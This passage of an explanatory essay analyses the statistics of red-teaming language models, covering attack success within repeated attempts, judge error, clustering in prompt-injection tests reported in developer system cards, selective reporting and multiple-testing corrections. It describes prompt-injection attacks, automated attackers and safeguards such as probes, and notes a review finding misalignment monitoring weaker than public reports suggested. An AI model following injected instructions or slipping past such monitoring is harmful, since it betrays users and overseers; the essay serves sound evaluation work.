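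If p_i is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and repeated attempts on that scenario are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The success rate within k attempts is the average of this quantity over all scenarios, so it depends on how the p_i are spread out as well as on their mean. Here are three models that each fail in 1% of single attempts:

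| Success probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Near zero in most scenarios, much higher in a few (beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9) | 1% | 7.0% | 22% |
| 50% in one scenario out of 50, zero in the rest | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A p-value for the one-attempt rate doesn't distinguish these models. A patient attacker could achieve nearly two-thirds of their goals against the first model but only 2% against the third, though the third has a serious weakness that an attacker can exploit half the time. For a given average one-attempt rate, the success rate within k attempts is highest when every scenario has the same rate, so assuming equal rates gives an upper bound.

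When k is large, the scenarios with very small p_i matter most. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined repeated attacks on leading models using 159 harmful requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But for most of the models, the average of this chance across all requests shrank much more slowly, because some requests had a tiny chance of succeeding on each attempt.

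These requests are hard to measure. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, giving a measured success rate of zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000. Plugging the observed rates into the formula gave predictions that were off by an average of 12 percentage points, while fitting a beta distribution reduced the error to 1.7. In the paper's comparison of two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower one-attempt success rate was ahead by the fifteenth attempt.

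### Best of 392 against one try

The earlier comparison between success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 mixed these two kinds of rate. For the method that scored 0.89, the original researchers generated eight outputs under each of 49 settings that control how a model picks its words. A scoring model chose the most promising of the 392 outputs, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. The researchers concluded that their method was more effective, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the numbers don't support this. The other method got only one output per request, although it had produced 500 candidate attacks per request along the way. A fairer comparison would have scored the best of 392 of those.

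Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on several versions of Llama 2, with the same 100 requests and 49 outputs per request under each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 outputs per model. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single output stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 outputs rose markedly as the settings made the outputs more random. The table above shows a similar pattern. The share rose because the extra randomness, while lowering the chance of success for many requests, raised it away from zero for others.

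Repeating 160 plain requests 50 times each produced a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had tested 17 attack methods on the same model and requests, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 variants worked. The best method scored 88%, give or take 4 points, and most scored below 60%. Plain repetition did about as well as the best specialized method. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% came from an unusually random setting, so the 5-point gap means little. Still, anyone who reports a success rate within k attempts should show that the method beats k plain repetitions.

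From cases like these, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying quantities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing. A rate within 392 attempts and a one-attempt rate fail this condition, as would two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another. Rates for two harm categories can fail it too, if the requests in one are simply easier.
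- **Measurement validity:** each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Requests that aren't really harmful violate this condition, and so do judges that make different mistakes on different models.

### Correcting for the judge

Judge error can reverse the ranking of two models. In a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

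If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can undo their effect on average by solving the earlier formula for the true success rate, α:

α = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample of outputs that people have labeled. In the earlier example, both models had a true rate of 50%, but the reported rates were 46% and 60%. Suppose the judge catches 76% of real successes against the first model and wrongly flags 16% of harmless outputs, while for the second model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The correction then gives 50% for both models.

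To reduce labeling, a tester might estimate the error rates on the first model and use them for both. The second model's corrected rate would then be (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this shortcut can produce a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. On a set of biology questions, the corrected scores placed the better of two models clearly behind the other. Fiedler suggests checking whether the formula's denominator is the same for both models, but warns that passing this check isn't enough. In the example above, the shortcut fails even though the denominator is 0.60 for both models.

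The denominator also determines how much the correction magnifies sampling error. If a judge catches 60% of successes and flags 40% of harmless outputs, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

Judges this weak may be common in red-teaming. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The four judges would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because another automated judge had already flagged every labeled output as harmful, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. Asking the same judge again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model gave only as much information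 as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Counting success within k attempts makes false positives much more damaging. If a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its outputs, with independent errors, nearly 40% of scenarios will show a "success" within 50 attempts, and 98% will within 392. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, which lowers these figures, but a high success rate within many attempts is still weak evidence until someone has reread the flagged outputs.

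### Does validity matter more than sampling error?

Chouldechova and colleagues say their main concern is validity, meaning bias and systematic mismeasurement, and that accounting for sampling variation is not enough to make a comparison meaningful. They are right about the comparisons they examine. With 100 requests per method, the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is about ten standard errors, so it would easily have passed a significance test whether or not the comparison was valid.

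More data can make a misleading difference look more convincing. In the example with reported rates of 46% and 60%, the two models are equally safe. With 100 independent attempts on each, the difference is about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. With 1,000 attempts on each, it is more than six, and the p-value is tiny. The result is correct in that the judge does flag one model more often, but a reader will take it as evidence that this model is less safe.

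Sampling error matters more when a developer claims that a failure rate is below a limit and the test is small. With a judge that misses one real success in five, the upper 95% confidence limit after 59 attempts with no recorded success rises from 4.95% to 4.95/0.8, or 6.2%. The developer can then no longer claim a rate below 5%, but the increase is small compared with the existing uncertainty, since the data already fit any rate from zero to about 5%. Clustering can raise the limit by more. If the 59 attempts covered only a handful of scenarios, the limit for scenarios in general could be several times higher, even with a perfect judge.

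A significance test has no definite null hypothesis until the tester has said which scenarios the claim covers, how many attempts an attacker gets and what counts as a success. The test is still necessary after that, because even a valid measurement on six scenarios has a sample of only six.

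## What do developers' safety reports show, and what do they leave out?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a section on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. For three of its tests, Anthropic gives the number of scenarios, the number of attempts on each, and success rates per attempt and per scenario, so a reader can redo much of the arithmetic.

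### Attacks written for other models

One test in the section reuses attacks from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company, in which participants try to inject instructions into leading models. The testers took attacks from 28 competition scenarios, removed duplicates and kept 1,130 that transferred well from one target model to another. They then estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed against each model within a given number of attempts.

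| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The last column extrapolates from the one-attempt rate, assuming that attempts are independent and every scenario is equally hard. The measured rates are lower, as would be expected if a few scenarios account for most of the successes. The size of Opus 5's lead therefore depends on the number of attempts. Sol is about 16 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 on a single attempt and 10 times as vulnerable within 15 attempts, and Anthropic quotes the smaller ratio.

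Keeping only attacks that transfer makes the test harder by removing weak ones. But competitors didn't write these attacks for Opus 5, while a model that took part in the competition faces attacks tailored to it. Anthropic warns that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable for this reason. With over a thousand attacks, a significance test between the two models could easily produce a very small p-value, even though part of the difference would come from which model the competitors had been attacking.

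The testers also ran Claude models without additional safeguards but accessed other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would favor those models, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

### Forty-five successes in 13 scenarios

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice, which made 200 attempts on each scenario. For browser use, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table converts Anthropic's percentages for Opus 5 into counts. All rows are for the model with extended thinking, where it reasons at length before it acts.

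| Test | Attempts | Successes | Scenarios with a success | Expected number if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 45 | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Coding, with probes | 8,000 | 14 | 4 of 40 | 12 |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 15 | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser use | 1,290 | about 48 | 11 of 129 | 41 |

Probes are an extra safeguard. They inspect what the agent is about to read and flag likely injections. In every row, the successful attempts fall in far fewer scenarios than they would if each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, so an error bar that treats the attempts as independent is too narrow.

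Anthropic doesn't publish the number of successes in each scenario of the coding test, so readers can't calculate the correct standard error, but they can find limits for it. If the 45 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 13 scenarios, the clustered standard error would be 0.13 percentage points. If one scenario had 33 successes and the other 12 had one each, it would be 0.41 points. The standard error for independent attempts is 0.08 points, so the correct one is about 1.6 to 4.8 times as large.

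This affects the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, which had about 25 successes in seven scenarios. Anthropic calls Opus 5 "somewhat less robust" than Sonnet 5 on this test. If all attempts were independent, the difference would be 2.4 standard errors and significant at the 0.05 level. With clustering, it could be much stronger evidence or almost none, depending on how the successes were spread and whether they occurred in the same scenarios for both models. Each model's success counts for the 40 scenarios would settle the question.

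The coding results also give a rough measure of chance variation. Against Claude Mythos 5, Shade succeeded at least once in 8 scenarios without probes and in 11 with them. Probes are unlikely to help an attacker, so the increase is probably luck. A difference of three scenarios between two models could also be luck. Anthropic bolds the best score in each column and underlines the second best, and notes that this ignores the margin of error. These tables don't include the margin, so readers can't tell which bold figures reflect a real lead.

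### One vulnerable scenario out of 14

All 15 successes in the computer-use test came from one scenario. Shade succeeded on 7.5% of its attempts there and never succeeded in 2,600 attempts on the other 13 scenarios, so the published average of 0.54% doesn't match the success rate in any scenario. For a claim about new scenarios, the sample size is 14, and Shade succeeded in one. If those 14 were a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios in which Shade can succeed within 200 attempts would be about 30%.

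Anthropic considers chance at one point. Without extended thinking, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on, and Anthropic explains that this was a single extra success in 2,800 attempts and "not distinguishable from noise". With extended thinking, successes fell from 15 to seven when the probes were on. Anthropic reports this apparent improvement without a similar caution, although these successes also came from a single scenario with 200 attempts in each condition, and the difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level either.

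Percentages can hide how few scenarios a test has. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from an earlier Anthropic system card that attackers using up to 200 attempts got past Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Successes in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios would give those percentages. The July tables give such results as fractions, which show the sample size.

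### Zero out of 129

The card's most widely noticed result came from the browser test, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode combines the probes with a program that blocks dangerous actions. The upper limit from the first section, about 2.3% of scenarios, holds if the scenarios are a random sample. The clustering in the test without safeguards rules out treating all 1,290 attempts as independent, which would give a limit of 0.23%.

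Anthropic curated the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and kept only those in which the model was certain to see the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the attacks may have been easier to resist than new ones would be. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that the browser attacks in that card came from testing Claude Opus 4.7, and that testers then applied them to newer models. If the July test used attacks of the same origin, the limit of 2.3% is weak evidence of how often an attacker who studies Opus 5 and its safeguards directly would succeed.

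The Decoder suggested in its headline that Opus 5 might have solved the problem. Anthropic's own table points to auto mode instead:

| Model, with extended thinking | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 is clearly more robust than Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, the two differ by one scenario, a difference that no reasonable test would find significant. Auto mode also cut attackers' success against Mythos 5 from more than half of the scenarios to none.

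### The same model in September

Anthropic tested Opus 5 again for the September card. Most of the results were worse.

| Test of Opus 5 | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, success per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, scenarios with a success | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Refusal of malicious requests to a coding agent | 89.0% | 83.6% |

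The September figure does not necessarily reflect a change in Opus 5, because the collection of attacks had grown to 1,804, in 37 scenarios, and Anthropic had begun to run outside tests with its filters on. These filters hand some risky requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to attack. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the valid requests in the coding test of Opus 5, so the September figure describes two models working together. Anthropic attributes changes in the refusal rates to updates in the evaluation, which still had 61 malicious prompts with ten runs each.

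The September card also corrects a mistake. Gray Swan had labeled some runs "without thinking" even though the newer Claude models were still deciding for themselves when to think. In July, Anthropic had reported that the success rate without thinking fell from 17.44% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Opus 5, but thinking was off for Opus 4.8 and partly on for Opus 5. The improvement may still be real, since Opus 5 also did far better with extended thinking, but a p-value for the published difference could not have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the thinking setting.

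Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. If attempts are assumed to be independent, as is usual, the weaker attacker's 45 successes in July would have been overwhelming evidence that the failure rate was below 5%. The handover to Opus 4.8 cannot explain the whole increase. Even if Opus 4.8 had again answered 57% of requests and failed every time, Opus 5 would still have failed on about 79% of the rest.

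The choice of attacker also changed which model did better. Opus 5 had a lower attack success rate than Fable 5.1 against the weaker version of the attacker (2.68% versus 9.26%) but a higher one against the stronger version (90.93% versus 56.87%). Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, because it trained on the same 40 scenarios, but plans to make it the main coding benchmark. Anthropic reported this bad result even though it could have left it out.

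The same card contains an example of reading too much into a small difference. On Gray Swan's collected attacks, Anthropic concludes that handing requests to an older model does "not degrade robustness". Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded once in 1,653 runs when the older model answered and four times in 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. Those rates are nearly equal, but even if the runs are independent, one success in 1,653 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29%, four times the rate measured for Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the weaker Shade, the handover made a large difference. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that the older model answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

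### From the tables to the headline

Summaries can also omit results that appear in the full report. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, Anthropic writes that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on "every prompt injection evaluation we report", but adds that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the weakness concerns text that users paste in themselves. The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" and doesn't mention the exception. This is true of the tests in the card's comparison, but it would mislead a company whose employees often paste outside text into the model.

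The phrase "we report" also limits the claim to published evaluations. Doing at least as well on all of them is impressive if Anthropic published every evaluation it ran, but less so if it chose which ones to publish after seeing the results.

Failure rates for OpenAI's models also vary with where an attack enters the system. In August 2026, the company added prompt-injection results to its system card for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed directly into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. An overall rate would depend on how many attacks of each kind OpenAI included. Readers therefore can't use the companies' own figures to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's unless both companies used the same attacks, attempt limits and safeguards.

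Gray Swan tested several companies' models on the same collection of attacks, which is better than testing each model on different attacks. In the September results, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but the results appear in the system card for Fable 5.1, the model that performed best.

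Maier (2026) objects more broadly in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that nobody outside Anthropic can check the Opus 5.5 launch page's comparison of the new model with the old one. He finds the page clear and doesn't accuse the company of dishonesty, but his objection would apply even if every figure were right.

### Omissions and the reasons for them

Anthropic explains several gaps in its reports. It retired an older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer showed differences between them. A developer trying to hide bad results would not usually drop a test on which its models do well, and running a saturated test wastes effort. However, readers can no longer follow a single measure over time.

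In September, Anthropic also stopped reporting results for some older models because participants in Gray Swan's competition had targeted them. Attacks written for one model are likely to make it look worse than a model that nobody targeted, so leaving out the targeted models removes a known bias. A developer could misuse this rule by applying it only when it helped, but Anthropic states it as a general rule and describes what it changed.

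The missing bug bounty results matter more. Earlier system cards included results from a live program in which people attacked the newest model directly. According to a footnote in the Opus 5 card, the program for this model was still being set up and its results would be added later. Because the coding attacker had trained on earlier models, the card was published without the test closest to a determined person attacking Opus 5 itself.

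Developers withhold some information for reasons unrelated to how good their results look. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the Opus 5 card's alignment section with internal discussions, and the instructions listed what the company preferred not to publish: competitively sensitive information, details that might help people misuse the model, and claims it could not yet support. A full description of a successful attack can be dangerous, but withholding the number of test runs is much harder to defend, since an attacker could learn almost nothing from it.

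The prompt-injection section doesn't give that number or state how many snapshots of the model Anthropic tested for prompt injection. For catastrophic risk, Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend. The rule that published results come from the final snapshot, unless otherwise stated, prevents a developer from publishing the score of a safer snapshot than the one on sale, but a developer could still choose the final snapshot partly for its score or run the final test more than once. Mythos 5's review also flagged inconsistent references to snapshots in the draft, and Anthropic revised the section in response.

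The section also sets no failure rate that would have delayed the release. Without such a limit, a test has no null hypothesis of an unsafe model to reject, and readers have to decide whether 13 scenarios out of 40 is good enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the biological-risk results in Anthropic's November card. The scores rose but did not trigger the next risk threshold, and he asks what kind of higher score would have.

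### Twenty-seven private variants

These gaps show that Anthropic had the opportunity to run several batches and publish the best, but they don't prove that it did. The best-documented case of AI developers testing many versions and publishing results for only a few comes from a capability ranking, not from safety tests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. Some developers could enter unreleased variants of a model under code names and decide afterwards which score to make public. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

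The researchers simulated a developer who enters several variants of a model and keeps the best. With ten variants, the top score rose by roughly 100 points. They also tried this on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart and two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

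The paper also criticizes unequal access to Arena data, estimating that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than 30%. In one experiment, raising Arena data from zero to 70% of the training mix increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with more of this data can therefore tune a model to the ranking, which is a different advantage from picking the best of many scores.

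LMArena disputed the paper, saying that it contained factual errors, that LMArena's policy on private testing was public, and that the simulation was misleading. It offered the analogy that the basketball player Stephen Curry has the best three-point percentage in the league because he is a better shooter, not because taking the maximum over all players creates a statistical illusion. It also argued that new votes after a model's release correct an inflated score.

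Both sides have a point, because the best of many scores can be high through luck or because that variant is better. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the best score will be about ten points too high on average. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than the standard error, so most of the gain would come from real differences in quality. That part of the gain is not misleading as long as the developer releases the variant that earned the score. New votes on that variant remove the part due to luck, just as new attacks would in a safety test.

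It is well established that developers tested models privately on the Arena and published results selectively, but the size of the resulting bias is disputed. The Arena case makes it harder to assume that developers report every test they run when nobody requires them to. It does not show that they select their safety results in the same way, because a public ranking directly rewards a high score, and safety reports may face closer scrutiny from regulators and outside experts.

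### Evidence withheld from the public

Outside evaluators can sometimes see what a public report leaves out, but the developer may also review and edit what they publish. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to test Opus 5.5 before its release. It discloses that it drafted its summary for the system card, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. The evaluation covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its alignment, so it can't fill the gaps in the prompt-injection results.

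METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, is a rare example of withheld evidence changing an expert's judgment. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But METR had also seen examples omitted from the public report, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

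METR was reviewing an overall risk assessment, which rests on many kinds of evidence besides red-team success rates. Its finding doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples because they were unfavorable. Whatever the motive, readers with only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring, and they couldn't have corrected that with any calculation based on the published figures.

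## How can the number of tests be counted in the result?

A reader can correct for repeated testing only if the developer says how many tests it ran. The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. Suppose a developer may run up to 20 batches of attacks and publish the cleanest, and wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model that fails 5% of the time or more. If each batch must have a p-value of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to pass, the chance that any of the 20 passes wrongly is at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%. A clean batch of n attempts has a p-value of 0.95^n, so it needs 117 attempts to meet the 0.0025 threshold, compared with 59 for a threshold of 0.05. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of at least one clean batch in 20 is 4.8% with batches of 117, compared with 63% with batches of 59.

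The required batch size grows slowly, because the p-value of a clean batch shrinks exponentially as the batch gets longer. A developer who allows for 100 tries needs 149 clean attempts, and one who allows for 1,000 needs 194. But the correction makes each batch harder for a good model to pass. A model with a 1% failure rate gets through 117 attempts without a failure 31% of the time, compared with 55% for 59 attempts.

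### Three corrections for six harm categories

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Two other common corrections, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, use thresholds that depend on a p-value's rank. In the table, a red team made 200 attempts in each of six harm categories. Each category's p-value tests the unsafe null that attacks in that category succeed at least 5% of the time.

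| Harm category | Successes in 200 attempts | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 0.0023 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Fraud | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Weapons | 4 | 0.0264 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0.0264 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 0.0623 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
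| Privacy | 7 | 0.213 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Categories that pass | | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/6, so only cybersecurity passes. Holm compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Cybersecurity and fraud pass, and the procedure stops at weapons.

Benjamini-Hochberg passes every row down to the last one whose p-value is at or below its rank times 0.05/6. That row is self-harm, ranked fourth, with a threshold of 4 × 0.05/6 = 0.0333. Weapons also passes because it is higher in the table, even though its p-value exceeds its own threshold.

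Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one type I error in the whole set of tests, however the tests depend on each other. Holm's extra pass doesn't weaken this control. Suppose k of the categories are really unsafe. When Holm first passes one of them by mistake, all k are still on its list, so the threshold is then at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values is that small is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

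Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, which is a weaker guarantee. A developer who uses it to declare 40 categories safe can expect up to about two of them to be wrongly declared safe. Abuah (2026) explains in *TACET* that the guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but for six tests it divides every threshold by 2.45, so only cybersecurity would pass.

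If the red team draws separate attacks for each category, the p-values are independent even when the model's weaknesses are related, because the true failure rates are fixed and only the sampling is random. If it reuses the same attack templates in all six categories, the p-values are correlated, because a chance draw of weak templates lowers the measured failure rate in every category.

The choice of correction can matter less than the amount of data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulated pass/fail evaluations in which the power to identify the best option averaged 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 26.0% with Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni's family-wise error rate was 0.2% with 15 test items, far below the rate it allows, and 3.8% with 1,000 items.

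The family-wise error rate is the natural target for a list of categories that people will rely on individually. The false discovery rate suits a search for failure patterns, where a few false leads do little harm. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had AI models look for such patterns in other models, for example dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The search methods, one of which was a form of adaptive red-teaming, had false discovery rates of 40% or more without statistical testing. The researchers then spent half of each method's queries on the search and half on testing what it found. They applied a version of Benjamini-Hochberg that uses e-values, another measure of evidence, and is valid however the tests depend on one another. The false discovery rate fell to about the 10% target,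 but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries. None of the five tasks involved harmful behavior.

OpenAI has used a correction of this kind in a real safety evaluation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that no new type of misbehavior was common in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that at most ten new types existed and that their audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 items. A type with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with probability 0.005, which is 0.05 divided by the ten assumed types. The audit found no new type, so they could rule out any with a higher rate.

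Without the correction, the limit would have been 0.0022%, so allowing for ten types made little difference. The assumption that the audit misses nothing matters more, and the paper's evidence for it comes from one fairly common behavior that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

### What belongs in one family?

A family is the set of tests that share one limit on false positives. It should include every test that could have produced the published claim if the results had come out differently. If a developer tests five snapshots of a model and would have released whichever did best, all five tests belong in the family. If it tests the first four only to guide training and bases the claim on new attempts against the fifth, only the test of the fifth belongs.

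Two judges that score the same outputs also count as a family of two tests if the developer reports the more favorable result. The judges will usually agree, so Bonferroni overcorrects. Naming one judge in advance avoids the need for a correction.

Separate releases usually belong in separate families, since each release is its own decision. But if a model fails and the developer retrains and retests it, all the tests for that release form one family. A regulator may also care about a larger family that includes every company's tests. If 20 companies each test one model that sits exactly at the limit, at least one model will probably pass, even if every company follows the rules. It would be odd to make each company correct for its competitors' tests. The regulator could instead ask every company for 90 clean attempts, which lowers the error rate per model to 1%.

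Developers can also abuse the choice of family. Suppose a category has a p-value of 0.04 and the other five in its family have much larger ones. Benjamini-Hochberg requires 0.0083, so the category fails. If the developer adds 24 categories that no modern model ever fails, the same p-value ranks 25th out of 30, its threshold rises to 0.0417, and the category passes. It still fails under Holm, because the threshold after the 24 easy passes is still 0.05/6.

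None of these corrections works if the developer understates the number of tests. A developer who runs 20 batches but reports only five would need 90 clean attempts in a single batch for an apparent error rate of 5%. If the true failure rate is 5%, however, the chance that at least one of the 20 batches is clean is 18%.

A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can calculate the largest number at which the result would still be significant. Under the Bonferroni correction, that maximum is 0.05 divided by the p-value. For 59 clean attempts, it is one test. For 200 clean attempts, it is about 1,400, so a reader could accept the result without knowing exactly how many batches the developer discarded. This calculation accounts for repeated batches against the same limit, but not for a biased judge or attacks that resemble each other.

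### One safe category or all of them

The right procedure depends on the claim. To claim that at least one of six categories is safe, a developer must reject the null hypothesis that all six are unsafe. This test uses the smallest of the six p-values, which needs a correction because any of the six could be the smallest by luck. With the Bonferroni correction, one category must have no successful attacks in 94 attempts.

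To claim that every category is safe, the developer has to reject the null that at least one is unsafe. This requires the largest p-value to be at most 0.05, with no correction for the number of tests. If fraud is unsafe, for example, the model gets a false pass only when fraud and all the other categories pass, and fraud passes at most 5% of the time. Adding categories can't increase this probability, because the model has to pass those too. This is true however the tests depend on one another. The largest p-value in the table is 0.213, so the data don't support the claim that all six categories are safe, though they do support the claim that at least one is.

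Requiring every category to pass reduces power instead. A model with a 1% failure rate in all six categories has only a 2.9% chance of getting through six batches of 59 attempts without a failure. With 200 attempts per category and up to four failures allowed in each, it passes about 73% of the time. A developer who plans to make this claim therefore needs larger batches, even though it can use the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

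A claim that names the safe categories falls between these two, and Holm is a good choice for it.

When testers are looking for problems, correcting for multiple tests protects the developer from false alarms but makes it easier to miss problems that could harm the public. Suppose a tester makes 59 attempts in each of six categories and raises an alarm if any category's results reject the null hypothesis that the model is safe. The tester needs seven successful attacks in one category without a correction and nine with Bonferroni. With the correction, testing more categories makes it harder to raise an alarm. Retesting the suspicious category with new attacks is usually better than requiring more successes, because it filters out false alarms without ignoring the first warning.

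### Confirmation on fresh attempts

A developer that retests also doesn't need to count its earlier tests. If it settles every choice, then runs 59 new attacks and publishes the result, the 5% guarantee holds whether it previously ran two batches or 2,000, because it couldn't have adapted its choices to attacks that weren't available yet.

Running a separate confirmation batch can take fewer attempts than correcting for the number of tests. Twenty exploratory batches of 59 attempts plus one confirmation batch of the same size come to 1,239 attempts, while the correction requires 20 batches of 117, or 2,340 attempts.

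The confirmation attempts must be new in the way that matters for the claim. If the red team found a weakness and the developer trained the model to resist it, more attempts on the same scenarios would mostly measure how well the model learned those scenarios. A claim about attacks in general needs new scenarios as well as new attempts.

The confirmation also has to be a single test. If a developer who fails it may draw another 59 attacks and try again, a model at the limit has a 9.5% chance of passing within two tries. The developer can plan for retries by dividing the 5% among them, with each portion half the one before, so that the total never exceeds 5% however many tries follow. A first confirmation at 0.025 then takes 72 clean attempts, a second at 0.0125 takes 86 and a third at 0.00625 takes 99. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides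 its allowed error among successive updates to an AI agent, and states that this is valid only if the developer freezes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample for it.

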